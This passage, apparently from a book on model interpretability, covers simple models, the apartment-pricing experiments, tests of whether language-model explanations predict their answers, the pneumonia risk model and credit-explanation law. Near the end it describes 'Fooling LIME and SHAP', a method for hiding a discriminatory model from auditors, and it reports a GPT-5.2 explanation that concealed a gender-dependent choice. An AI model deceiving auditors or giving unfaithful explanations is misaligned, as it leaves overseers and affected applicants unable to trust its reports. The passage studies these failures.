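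Rudin doubts that the market will solve the problem, since a company can hardly charge for each use of a rule list that anyone can copy. One proposal would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder one would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

Rudin admits that images are harder for this programme, because a short list of pixels means nothing to anyone. Her group has instead built networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of its picture with parts of training pictures, such as the head of a typical clay-colored sparrow. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were adapted from. But the comparison happens in a layer at the end of the network, and the earlier layers still determine what counts as similar, so a person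 can follow the last step without being able to work through the rest.

No known rule list can translate a contract or write a computer program, as language models can. Rudin's ban would not cover these uses, because it applies only where an interpretable model does the job equally well. This partly explains why the two research communities differ. Fairness and accountability researchers often study systems that score people from a table of facts, where replacing the model is a realistic demand. Alignment researchers mostly study systems that nobody knows how to replace, so they try to reverse-engineer them. The two fields overlap when an organisation uses a language model for a decision that a rule list could make just as well, and Rudin's argument applies in full to those cases.

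A readable rule can also be unjust. The list above flags a 19-year-old man with a clean record but not a 19-year-old woman with three previous offences. It doesn't mention race, and when the researchers offered race to CORELS as an input, none of the best lists used it. Yet the lists' mistakes fell on Black and white defendants about as unequally as those of COMPAS. Angelino and colleagues point out that Black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had more previous crimes, 4.4 on average against 2.6. They do not claim that their lists are fair, and they warn against making policy with them, partly because the lists don't account for the consequences of each kind of mistake. They do claim that fairness is much easier to debate when everyone can see the model.

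### The apartment experiments

Much of the case for simple models assumes that people make better decisions with a model they can follow. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data.

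Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. Some people had a model that used only two of these facts, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had a model that used all eight. Half the people with each model could see its weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, and the other half saw only its prediction. The researchers chose apartments for which the two models gave the same rounded price, with one exception, so the four groups differed almost only in what they could see of the model. A fifth group had no model.

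In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments. For each of twelve new apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and estimated the price themselves.

**Simulating the model.** People who could see the weights of the two-input model guessed its predictions most accurately. People who could see all eight weights did worst, even compared with those who saw no weights. This supports Lipton's point that simulatability depends on a model's size, since few people can do arithmetic with eight weights in their heads.

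The model was more accurate than the participants on ordinary apartments, so they would have done better on average by copying it. The researchers expected people to follow a simple, visible model more closely than a complicated, hidden one, but found no significant difference. This was despite people reporting slightly more confidence in the simple model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

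**Catching the model's mistakes.** The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overprices a small apartment with too many of them. The study included a made-up apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who saw the weights could have worked out that the two extra bathrooms added $700,000, but they corrected the price less than people who did not see the weights.

The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to those in the rest of the country, gave much the same results. In the third, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw any model, and visible weights made no difference to how well they corrected mistakes. The researchers suspected that the many numbers on the screen had been distracting people from the apartment itself. To test this, they showed some of the 800 participants in the fourth experiment a message pointing out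 the apartment's odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the weights again did worse when there was no message, but the gap essentially disappeared when there was one.

The distraction theory fits these results well, although nobody measured where people were looking. It is less certain how far the results extend to courts or hospitals. The participants were members of the public who earned a dollar or two and had a few minutes' experience with one linear formula. A judge who used the same rule list every week might learn where it goes wrong. Visible weights hindered participants as they priced one apartment after another, but helped the researchers, who had time to study the model and used the weights to design odd apartments that it would misprice.

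### Predicting a language model from its explanation

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had measured simulatability as the gap between a model's prediction and a person's guess at it. Nobody can step through a language model's calculations, but researchers can test how well its explanations help someone guess its other answers. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that says dolphins swim because all aquatic animals swim. A reader would then expect it to say that starfish swim too. If it says they don't, the explanation has misled the reader, even though the answer about dolphins was correct.

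This is a weaker property than Lipton's. Readers see the explanation but not the computation, so an explanation can pass the test without being faithful. For example, if a model generates an explanation that it adds numbers by carrying the one, readers can easily predict its answer to the next sum even if it adds them in some other way.

The largest of these studies is by Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked 18 language models yes-or-no questions based on seven datasets, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon quit. Each model gave an answer and an explanation. Five other language models then tried to predict its answer to a changed question, usually about another real case from the same dataset that differed in one or two details. They did this once without the explanation and once with it. The study's main measure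 is the share of the predictors' mistakes that the explanation removes:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.1%, removing about 35% of their mistakes. Explanations helped for all 18 models, removing between 11% and 37% of mistakes.

Some of this gain has little to do with self-knowledge. Without an explanation, the predictors were too quick to assume that a changed question would get a changed answer, and almost any sensible reason for the original answer might correct this. Mayne and colleagues checked this by swapping in explanations from unrelated models that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, these removed 31.7% of mistakes, against 35.9% for the models' own explanations, and the difference was smaller in the other families. The researchers see the difference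 as evidence that models have information about themselves that other models lack, which may well be right, though the other models' explanations were nearly as useful.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects that existing tests of faithfulness do not suit language models, partly because a model can answer the same question differently each time. This randomness limits how much any explanation can help predict a model's answers. Mayne and colleagues ran one model, Qwen3-32B, many times and calculated that even a predictor who always knew its most likely answer would remove only 78% of prediction mistakes. The model's explanations removed 36%, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

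Depending on the model, between about 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue, explaining that it would not intervene because the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it made the car swerve into the men. The first explanation gave no indication that gender mattered. This pattern was not typical, however. In questions about people's incomes, explanations were more likely to mislead when the changed detail was education or occupation, but not when it was race, sex or age.

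The predictors in that study were all language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) also tested 28 people, using the older GPT-4 and yes-or-no questions on general knowledge. Explanations raised the participants' accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while language models acting as predictors gained between 15 and 32 percentage points on average. Yet the participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly inferred how the model would answer a question about police officers. The human study was small, but it is a reason not to assume that an explanation that helps a language model will help a patient or a defendant.

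Researchers have also applied the test to tools that read a model's activations. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd behaviour from ordinary use and found by experiment which changes to the prompt would stop it. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 was asked to explain code containing a function with inputs named "max" and "min". It misstated the range of the function's results in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", so the original names had apparently caused the error.

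The researchers then had another language model predict whether such a change would matter. It could read the conversation, and in some trials it could also use one of three tools that describe activations in words. None of the tools improved its predictions. Their output usually mentioned both the relevant detail and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. One tool's output explicitly stated that the detail caused the behaviour in only 0.6% of the cases where this was true. The result is not evidence against methods that depend on intervention, because the researchers did not let the predictor alter activations, which would have been close to running the experiment itself.

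## The pneumonia risk model and the meaning of its parts

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit the patients at high risk and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and often safer, since hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions, but the researchers considered them too risky to try on patients and chose logistic regression instead.

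Two decades later, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) applied a model with 56 parts to the same data. There are too many parts to hold in mind at once, but a doctor can read each one separately.

### A sum of curves

Logistic regression gives each input one weight, so an extra year of age adds the same amount to the total at 30 as at 80. A generalized additive model, a type that statisticians invented in the 1980s, gives each input a curve instead. Caruana's team also added terms that depend on two inputs at once:

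log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = β<sub>0</sub> + Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *f*<sub>*j*</sub>(*x*<sub>*j*</sub>) + Σ<sub>*i*,*j*</sub> *f*<sub>*ij*</sub>(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>, *x*<sub>*j*</sub>)

Here *p* is the probability that the patient dies, each *x* is an input such as age, and each *f* is a curve or surface that training fits to the data. The left side is the log odds of death, the same quantity that logistic regression converts into a probability. The constant β<sub>0</sub> sets the average risk. Every other term averages zero over the training patients, so a positive value raises a patient's risk and a negative value lowers it.

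The data had 46 inputs, which form 1,035 possible pairs. The training software fits the single-input curves first, ranks the pairs by how well they explain the remaining errors, and keeps the best. Tests on held-back data supported keeping ten pairs, for a total of 56 terms.

A doctor sees each single-input term as a graph, with the input on the horizontal axis and its contribution to risk on the vertical axis. The age curve stays at about −0.27 until age 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches 0.35 at 86. Each term for a pair of inputs appears as a coloured map. In one map, cancer adds most to the risk of the youngest patients, possibly because their cancers began in childhood.

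The doctor adds up the values to get a prediction. About one patient in ten died, which corresponds to a starting total of −2.2. Being 86 adds 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If every other term were zero, the total would be at least −2.2 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.85, which is a risk of death of at least 30%.

The data covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died. The researchers trained the model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The researchers also tried the method on a much larger problem, predicting which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days of going home.

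| Model | AUC, death from pneumonia | AUC, return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model, single inputs only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forests | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 | 0.784 |

Random forests and LogitBoost, which combine too many small models for anyone to read the result, did little or no better than the additive model. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later conference abstract, reports that the additive model also matched the best of the 1990s neural networks on the pneumonia data. Logistic regression came last, even though medical experts had carefully divided its inputs, such as age, into ranges. When the researchers gave the additive model the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01, so most of its lead over logistic regression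 came from fitting its own curves to the data.

### Why asthma appeared to protect people

Another method in the 1990s project produced written rules, which were less accurate than the neural networks but which people could read. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

The pattern in the data was real. Doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Suppose that 5% of patients with asthma died after intensive care, compared with 11% of other patients, but that 30% of those with asthma would have died at home (these numbers are invented). The hospital records would include the 5% but not the 30%, so a model trained on them would rate people with asthma as especially safe to send home.

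The neural networks were trained on data from the same patients, so the researchers assumed the networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as removing the asthma input or retraining without the asthma patients. They rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually prompt care, and a network might have learned to treat pregnancy as a reason to send someone home. The logistic regression had the asthma problem too, but the researchers could see the negative weight and change it by hand.

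The 2015 model again gave asthma a negative term, which appeared on its own graph. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the team can set the term to zero, or that experts can redraw its graph so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Setting the term to zero barely affects the average prediction because the term already averages zero. Redrawing the graph relies on medical judgement because the data contain little about what happens to people with asthma who don't get intensive care.

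The graphs also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s project. This is better evidence for the value of readable terms than the asthma result, because everyone involved already knew to check asthma. The researchers suspect the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care, and recommend investigating before anyone uses the model.

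A test-set score would not have exposed any of this. The test patients came from the same records as the training patients, and those with asthma had received the same intensive care. The model's low risk predictions for them were therefore correct and helped its score, and repairing the asthma term might lower the score slightly. Lipton uses the case to illustrate a failure of transferability. If hospitals used the model to decide who needs care, people with asthma would lose the treatment that had made its predictions correct. In a talk, Caruana (2017) imagined a model with an AUC of 0.95, trained on a million patients, and argued that it would still be unsafe until an expert could understand and edit it.

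### Readable parts in a model nobody can simulate

Decomposability, in Lipton's account, matches what Yin Lou, a co-author of the pneumonia paper, had earlier called intelligibility. The pneumonia model fits it well. Doctors know what the inputs are, and the model only adds terms together, so the fever curve means the same thing whether or not the patient has asthma. Inputs that also appear in a pair require an extra step. To find what age contributes for a cancer patient, a doctor has to add the value on the age curve to the value on the age-and-cancer map.

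The model is much harder to simulate. Someone with all 56 graphs on paper could look up a patient's values and add them, but few people could do it in their heads, and in the apartment experiments even eight weights were too many. The hospital-return model has more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to simulate, so the researchers show it one patient at a time, with the largest contributions first. For one patient with a 93% predicted chance of returning, the top four were all counts of earlier hospital stays: 40 in total, 19 in the past year, 10 in the past six months and 4 in the past three. Such a list is faithful because its contributions are the actual numbers the model adds up, but it is incomplete because dozens of smaller terms may also matter.

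### Misleading inputs and unstable weights

A curve can be misread if its input isn't quite what its name suggests. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients have a heart rate of 0, which stands for "not measured" or "assumed normal", and nobody has a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The heart rate input therefore partly reflects what the staff thought worth writing down. The team discovered this only because the curve had an odd shape.

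The terms also depend on which other inputs the model has, like the weight on vaccination in Lipton's flu example. Invented figures for 2,000 people show how such a weight can change sign:

| People who caught flu | Vaccinated | Not vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 8 of 200 (4%) | 48 of 800 (6%) |
| 65 and over | 96 of 800 (12%) | 36 of 200 (18%) |
| Everyone | 104 of 1,000 (10.4%) | 84 of 1,000 (8.4%) |

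In each age group, vaccinated people catch flu a third less often than unvaccinated people. But older people are more likely both to catch flu and to be vaccinated, so vaccinated people catch it more often overall (bottom row). A logistic regression on these 2,000 people gives vaccination a weight of about +0.2 when it is the only input and about −0.5 when age group is added, and both weights summarise the data correctly.

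The same thing can happen less visibly in a large model. A patient's hospital stays in the past three months are also included in the six-month and twelve-month counts, so the credit each count gets is partly arbitrary. This makes it hard for an auditor to tell whether a model penalises people for their age or sex, because the developer may be able to change the weight on age or sex considerably by adding a correlated input, with little effect on the predictions.

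### Associations and causes

Each term is exactly what the model adds to the total, but it doesn't explain what makes patients die. For example, the model gives a lower risk to patients who had no test for blood urea nitrogen, a sign of kidney trouble, but skipping the test would not save lives. The risk is probably lower because doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy.

The asthma term combines the danger of asthma with the benefit of intensive care, and the graph alone cannot separate them. Randomly varying care would directly test its effect, but this is usually unethical. The age curve also jumps slightly at 67, perhaps because people of that age had retired and changed their health insurance. Caruana and colleagues could not rule out chance or the influence of another variable, measured or not. They claim that readable terms let people notice such questions and then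 investigate them.

### Language models built to have readable parts

Most researchers who work on understanding language models try to recover readable features from an ordinary network after training. A smaller group instead changes the training so that the network has more readable parts to begin with.

The circuit for closing quotation marks, described earlier, came from one such effort at OpenAI. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. They gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. With so few connections, a network is less able to spread one concept over many neurons.

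The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks and found the smallest circuit for each. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

One task was to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list was inside another list. The circuit detects each opening bracket, averages that signal over all the text so far, and writes two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause a mistake. When they tried longer lists, the full model did fail, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Because they predicted the error before seeing it, this is strong evidence that they had read the circuit correctly.

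Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability, and the researchers think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best models. The researchers also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They needed about a day to interpret each circuit by hand, and these circuits were some of the simplest.

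Finding small circuits for chosen tasks also doesn't show how much of the whole network people can understand. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested the nonzero weights one at a time. They deleted a weight, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed, and had another language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. A rule passed if, on new text, restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage and restoring it everywhere else undid no more than 25%. On their strictest measure, 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model passed, as did 9.6% in a second sparse model, compared with 1.5% in the second model's ordinary counterpart. Sparse training helps, but most of the nonzero weights still have no short rule that passes, and a rule for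 when a weight matters does not fully explain what it does.

Another approach limits activations instead of weights. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trained a small model on children's stories and let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer's main processing block be active at a time. A language model wrote a description of each sampled neuron and used it to predict which new passages would activate that neuron. These predictions were right 87% of the time for the sparse model's neurons and 61% for those of an ordinary model that predicted text equally well, where random guessing would score 50%. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer to match the ordinary model's text prediction.

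Setting the other neurons to exactly zero matters because only weakening them was not enough in an earlier design that Barez and colleagues describe. The strongest neurons became more readable, but the weakened ones still carried mixtures of concepts, and a later step in the network could amplify them again.

The closest relative of the pneumonia model is Steerling-8B, which Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built at Guide Labs. It has 8 billion parameters and a vocabulary of over 33,000 labelled concepts. Its score for each possible output word is an exact sum:

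score = labelled concepts + unlabelled concepts + remainder

The first two parts are sums with one term per concept, so a developer can list the concepts that contributed most to a word, much as a doctor can list a patient's largest risks. This design reduces capability far less than sparse weights do. Steerling's average benchmark results were within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

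Editing it is messier than editing the asthma term. When the team subtracted the concept "academic and commercial publishing", unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely, so they now subtract it only from the words it makes more likely. The unlabelled concepts greatly outnumber the labelled ones, and training can cause a labelled concept to carry information that its label doesn't describe.

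More importantly, only Steerling's last step is a readable sum. The inputs to that sum are estimates of how strongly each concept is present, and they come from a large neural network that is no more readable than any other. The pneumonia model's inputs are facts in a patient's record, such as age and temperature, which a doctor can check.

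## The refused loan and the reasons owed to the applicant

A lender has less freedom than a hospital to use a model its staff cannot understand, because American and European law can require it to explain a refusal to the applicant. In April 2025 Amodei used this as an argument for interpretability research. He wrote that being unable to see inside a model is "literally a legal blocker" for some applications, such as mortgages, where decisions must be explainable by law, though he did not name the law. He added that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage in industries that highly value explanations.

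Amodei was promoting mechanistic interpretability, but lenders owe applicants a user-facing explanation. His claim therefore depends on whether a lender must reverse-engineer a model to explain a refusal truthfully.

### Specific reasons in American law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination in lending. Under Regulation B, which implements it, a lender has 30 days to tell an applicant its decision. A lender that refuses the loan must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. The lender cannot simply say that the applicant did not meet its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

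The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on this rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If a scoring system counts the age of the applicant's car, the lender must say so, even if the applicant cannot see what the car has to do with repaying a loan. The commentary also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

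The rule is strict about faithfulness but requires very little content. The lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) quotes a passage from the law's legislative history in which refused applicants were expected to learn more, for example that they had not lived in the area for long enough.

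In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the bureau applied the rule to complex models, telling lenders that they could not excuse a missing or vague reason by claiming that their algorithm was too complicated to understand. In a second circular, in 2023, it warned them not to choose the closest reason on the government's sample form if it was not the real one. The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, a few weeks after Amodei's essay, along with dozens of other documents, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*.

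The withdrawal left in place the rule that both circulars had interpreted, along with its commentary, and that rule has no exception for complex models. The law firm Venable reminded lenders in *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) that state and federal enforcement and private lawsuits would continue. But federal regulators have shown less interest in the subject since. The bureau has also weakened other parts of Regulation B, and two organisations sued over this in October 2026, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). A month later the advocacy group Better Markets complained that another federal regulator's AI framework for banks ignored the danger of algorithms denying credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

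### A ten-euro phone contract

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. Lawyers argued for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, until the EU's Court of Justice settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

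A mobile phone company refused a customer, identified in the judgment as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she could not be relied on to pay. When CK asked how the assessment had reached that result, the agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it sent her a score that showed very good credit. The explanation therefore apparently did not describe the calculation that had led to the refusal.

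The agency refused to reveal more because its method was a trade secret. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought CK should get the formula, her value for each factor, and a year's worth of scores calculated by the same rule, so she could check the explanation herself.

The Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. A complicated formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. An agency must give an explanation even if its system is complex.

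The court starts from the GDPR right to challenge an automated decision and have a human review it, which people can hardly exercise without knowing the reasons for the decision. A company that claims a trade secret must therefore give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. Eric Loomis had no such help in Wisconsin, where the judges did not see how COMPAS worked either.

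The right covers only decisions based *solely* on automated processing. The court had already eased this limit in an earlier case about credit scores. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a score itself counts as the decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A revised Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules have applied since 20 November 2026, goes further. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), borrowers can ask for an explanation and a human review whenever a credit check *involves* automated processing. The directive does not cover mortgages. The EU's AI Act contains a further right to explanation.

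### One refusal, several true explanations

Even when a lender knows exactly what its model computed, it has to choose what to tell the applicant. Suppose it scores people with this invented formula, where income and debt are in thousands of dollars:

score = 560 + 2 × income − 4 × debt + 5 × years in current job − 30 × late payments

One applicant earns $45,000, owes $20,000, has been in her job for two years and has never paid a bill late. She scores 560 + 90 − 80 + 10 − 0 = 580, which is below the pass mark of 600, so the lender refuses her.

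**Principal reasons.** The American commentary suggests two ways to find these. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. It may also use any other method that gives similar results. With invented averages, the two comparisons look like this:

| | Applicant | Average, just passed | Average, all applicants | Points compared with just passed | Points compared with all applicants |
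|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $45,000 | $51,000 | $55,000 | −12 | −20 |
| Debt | $20,000 | $12,000 | $16,000 | −32 | −16 |
| Years in job | 2 | 4 | 8 | −10 | −30 |
| Late payments | 0 | 1 | 1 | +30 | +30 |
| Score | 580 | 604 | 616 | −24 | −36 |

If the lender gives two reasons, the comparison with people who barely passed produces "debt" and "income", while the comparison with all applicants produces "length of employment" and "income". With a formula this short, the lender could list all three weak points. A real model may use dozens of inputs, in which case the lender has to leave some reasons out.

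**Shapley attributions** come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. For a credit score, the calculation starts from the average applicant, who scores 616 points. It then replaces the average values with the real applicant's values, one input at a time, and records how much the score changes at each step. These changes can depend on the order, so the calculation goes through all 24 orders of the four inputs and averages the changes for each input.

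In a linear model, the order makes no difference. Replacing the average income with the applicant's changes the score by 2 × (45 − 55) = −20, whether or not her debt has gone in already. For every input, the attribution is therefore

weight × (applicant's value − average value).

These are the numbers in the table's last column. They add up to −36, the difference between her score and the average score, as Shapley attributions always do. So for a linear model, a popular machine learning technique gives the same answer as a method that American regulators published in 1985. If the calculation started from the average person who just passed, it would give the numbers in the other column.

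The formula assumes that the inputs are independent. If people with long employment also tend to earn more, learning that someone has spent only two years in a job lowers their expected income, and some versions of the method attribute part of the effect of low income to employment. The order in which inputs are considered also matters when they interact, as in a model that penalises debt only below a certain income.

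*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed telling people the smallest change to their data that would have led to a different result. Our applicant is 20 points short. She could make that up with $5,000 less debt, $10,000 more income or four more years in her job. The lender might write, "With $5,000 less debt, you would have been approved." But if the lender had chosen its principal reasons by comparing her with all applicants, its notice might not have mentioned debt.

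Dollars and years have no common unit, so to find the smallest of the three changes, most methods divide each one by how much that input typically varies among the people in the lender's data. If the typical variation is $10,000 for debt, $16,000 for income and five years for employment, the three changes have sizes of 0.5, 0.625 and 0.8, and the lender recommends paying off debt. Another lender with the same formula might have data in which income typically varies by $25,000. The income change then has a size of 0.4, and that lender tells the same applicant to earn more.

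Each of the three changes would be enough on its own to get her the loan, so none of them is necessary. Nearly all existing methods explain a decision by naming sufficient changes like these, according to *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026). An applicant who is told only about her debt could easily conclude that it was the whole problem.

Barocas and colleagues argue that principal reasons and counterfactuals serve different purposes. Principal reasons justify the decision by identifying what counted most against the applicant, while counterfactuals give the applicant advice on what to do next. Lenders and researchers rarely discuss the choice between them or even notice they have made it.

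### When good advice fails

Suppose the lender tells the applicant to earn $10,000 more, and she finds a new job that pays it. She gains 20 points for income but loses 10 because her years in the job fall from two to zero. She applies again, scores 590 and is refused. If she had stayed in her old job for another year, a rise of $7,500 would have been enough. The advice was correct under the formula, but only if she could raise her income and keep everything else the same. She had no way of knowing that her length of employment mattered, because the lender hadn't mentioned it.

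Barocas and colleagues use a similar case to show that a change in an input may have little to do with anything a person can do. A lender also can't see the rest of the applicant's life. For example, she may need a new job for its health insurance, regardless of how it affects her credit.

Lenders also retrain their models regularly, so paying off $5,000 may no longer be enough by the time she has done it. Wachter and colleagues have argued that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise that the lender must keep even if it has since replaced the model. Another problem is that a complicated model's score need not rise or fall steadily as one factor increases. It might score people who have been in a job for two to four years higher than those who have stayed for five or more, in which case an applicant given the reason "length of employment" can't tell whether hers was too short or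 too long.

Real lenders also set an interest rate, so the easiest change that gets an applicant approved may get them an expensive loan. A lender could choose advice that steers applicants towards the loans that earn it the most.

A more serious problem is that helpful advice can conceal an objectionable reason. Suppose that the 560 in our formula is really 585, with 25 points taken off for living in a particular district. "With $5,000 less debt, you would have been approved" is still true. But the applicant would have scored 605 and got her loan if she had lived somewhere else, and a method that looks for changes she can easily make won't reveal this. A list of principal reasons can. If one applicant in ten lives in the district, she is 22.5 points below the average on that factor, which puts it second on the list when she is compared with all applicants.

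Lenders could avoid some of these problems by offering many counterfactuals and letting people choose. But the three in our example already reveal that $1,000 of debt counts for as much as $2,000 of income or about ten months in a job. A few more refusals would expose the whole formula, and lenders often use such explanations to avoid exposing it. Barocas and colleagues suggest that lenders should at least have to disclose how they generate explanations, and perhaps should have a legal duty to act in applicants' interest, as a lawyer does for a client. They offer an argument without experimental evidence, and they call for research into what people do after receiving these explanations.

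### Challenging the decision

Advice about future applications doesn't help someone whom the lender should have approved this time. Suppose our applicant really owes $14,000, but the lender's records still include a $6,000 loan that she has repaid. Her correct score is 604. A notice that mentions debt might prompt her to check for an error, but one that mentions only employment and income would not, even if it followed an approved method exactly. The lender would help her most by sending her the debt figure it used.

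European law treats this as a separate right. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court of Justice pointed out that a different part of the same article lets people see their personal data and check that the data are correct. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that Colorado will introduce a similar right on 1 January 2027. Banks there will have to show customers all the data that an AI system used to deny them a loan or an account, and give them a way to correct mistakes.

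Correcting the data helps only people whose data are wrong. An applicant who suspects discrimination needs to know how the lender treats other people, which she can't learn from an explanation of her own case.

### Explanations that hide the real reason

So far the lender has been able to read its own formula. If the model is too complicated for that, it can estimate each input's contribution from outside, and the two best-known tools for this are LIME and SHAP. They alter an applicant's details in many ways, run each altered application through the model, and look for a simple linear model that imitates the results. In other words, they choose the linear model *g* that makes this as small as possible:

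Σ π(*x*′) [*f*(*x*′) − *g*(*x*′)]² + Ω(*g*)

Here *f* is the lender's model and each *x*′ is an altered application. The weight π(*x*′) is larger for applications the method treats as closer to the real one, and Ω penalises a complicated *g*. The tools differ mainly in their π and Ω. LIME sets them by rules of thumb, and SHAP sets them so that the results approximate Shapley attributions.

Many of the altered applications that LIME and SHAP generate are implausible, such as one from a 20-year-old who has spent fifteen years in the same job. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) describes how a dishonest lender could exploit this. A lender that wants to use a discriminatory model but has to let regulators test it could train a detector to tell real applications from altered ones. It would then use the discriminatory model for applications that look real and a harmless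 model for those that look altered, so the explanations from LIME and SHAP would mostly reflect the harmless model.

The researchers tried this on three datasets: ProPublica's COMPAS data, records of crime in American communities, and data on 1,000 German loan applicants. Their discriminatory models used only race or, for the loans, gender. The harmless model used a made-up input unrelated to race in the first two datasets, and loan payments relative to income in the third.

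| Data | Hidden input | Test cases where LIME missed it as the top factor | Test cases where SHAP missed it as the top factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race | 100% | 84% |
| Crime in communities | Race | 100% | 100% |
| German loans | Gender | 91% | 85% |

Before the attack, LIME correctly identified race as the only input that mattered in one COMPAS case, with a weight of −0.42. Afterwards, it gave race a weight of 0 and the made-up input a weight of 0.42.

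SHAP was harder to fool. When the harmless model used two made-up inputs instead of one, the attack removed race from first place in only 67% of COMPAS cases and 71% of the crime cases. The researchers attribute this to SHAP's rule that attributions must add up to the difference between the model's prediction and its average prediction, which tends to spread them over several inputs, including race. The versions built to fool LIME made the same decisions on real cases as the original discriminatory models, but those built to fool SHAP agreed with the originals on only 91% of the COMPAS cases, 80% of the loans and 75% of the crime cases, because the detector sometimes misclassified real cases as altered ones.

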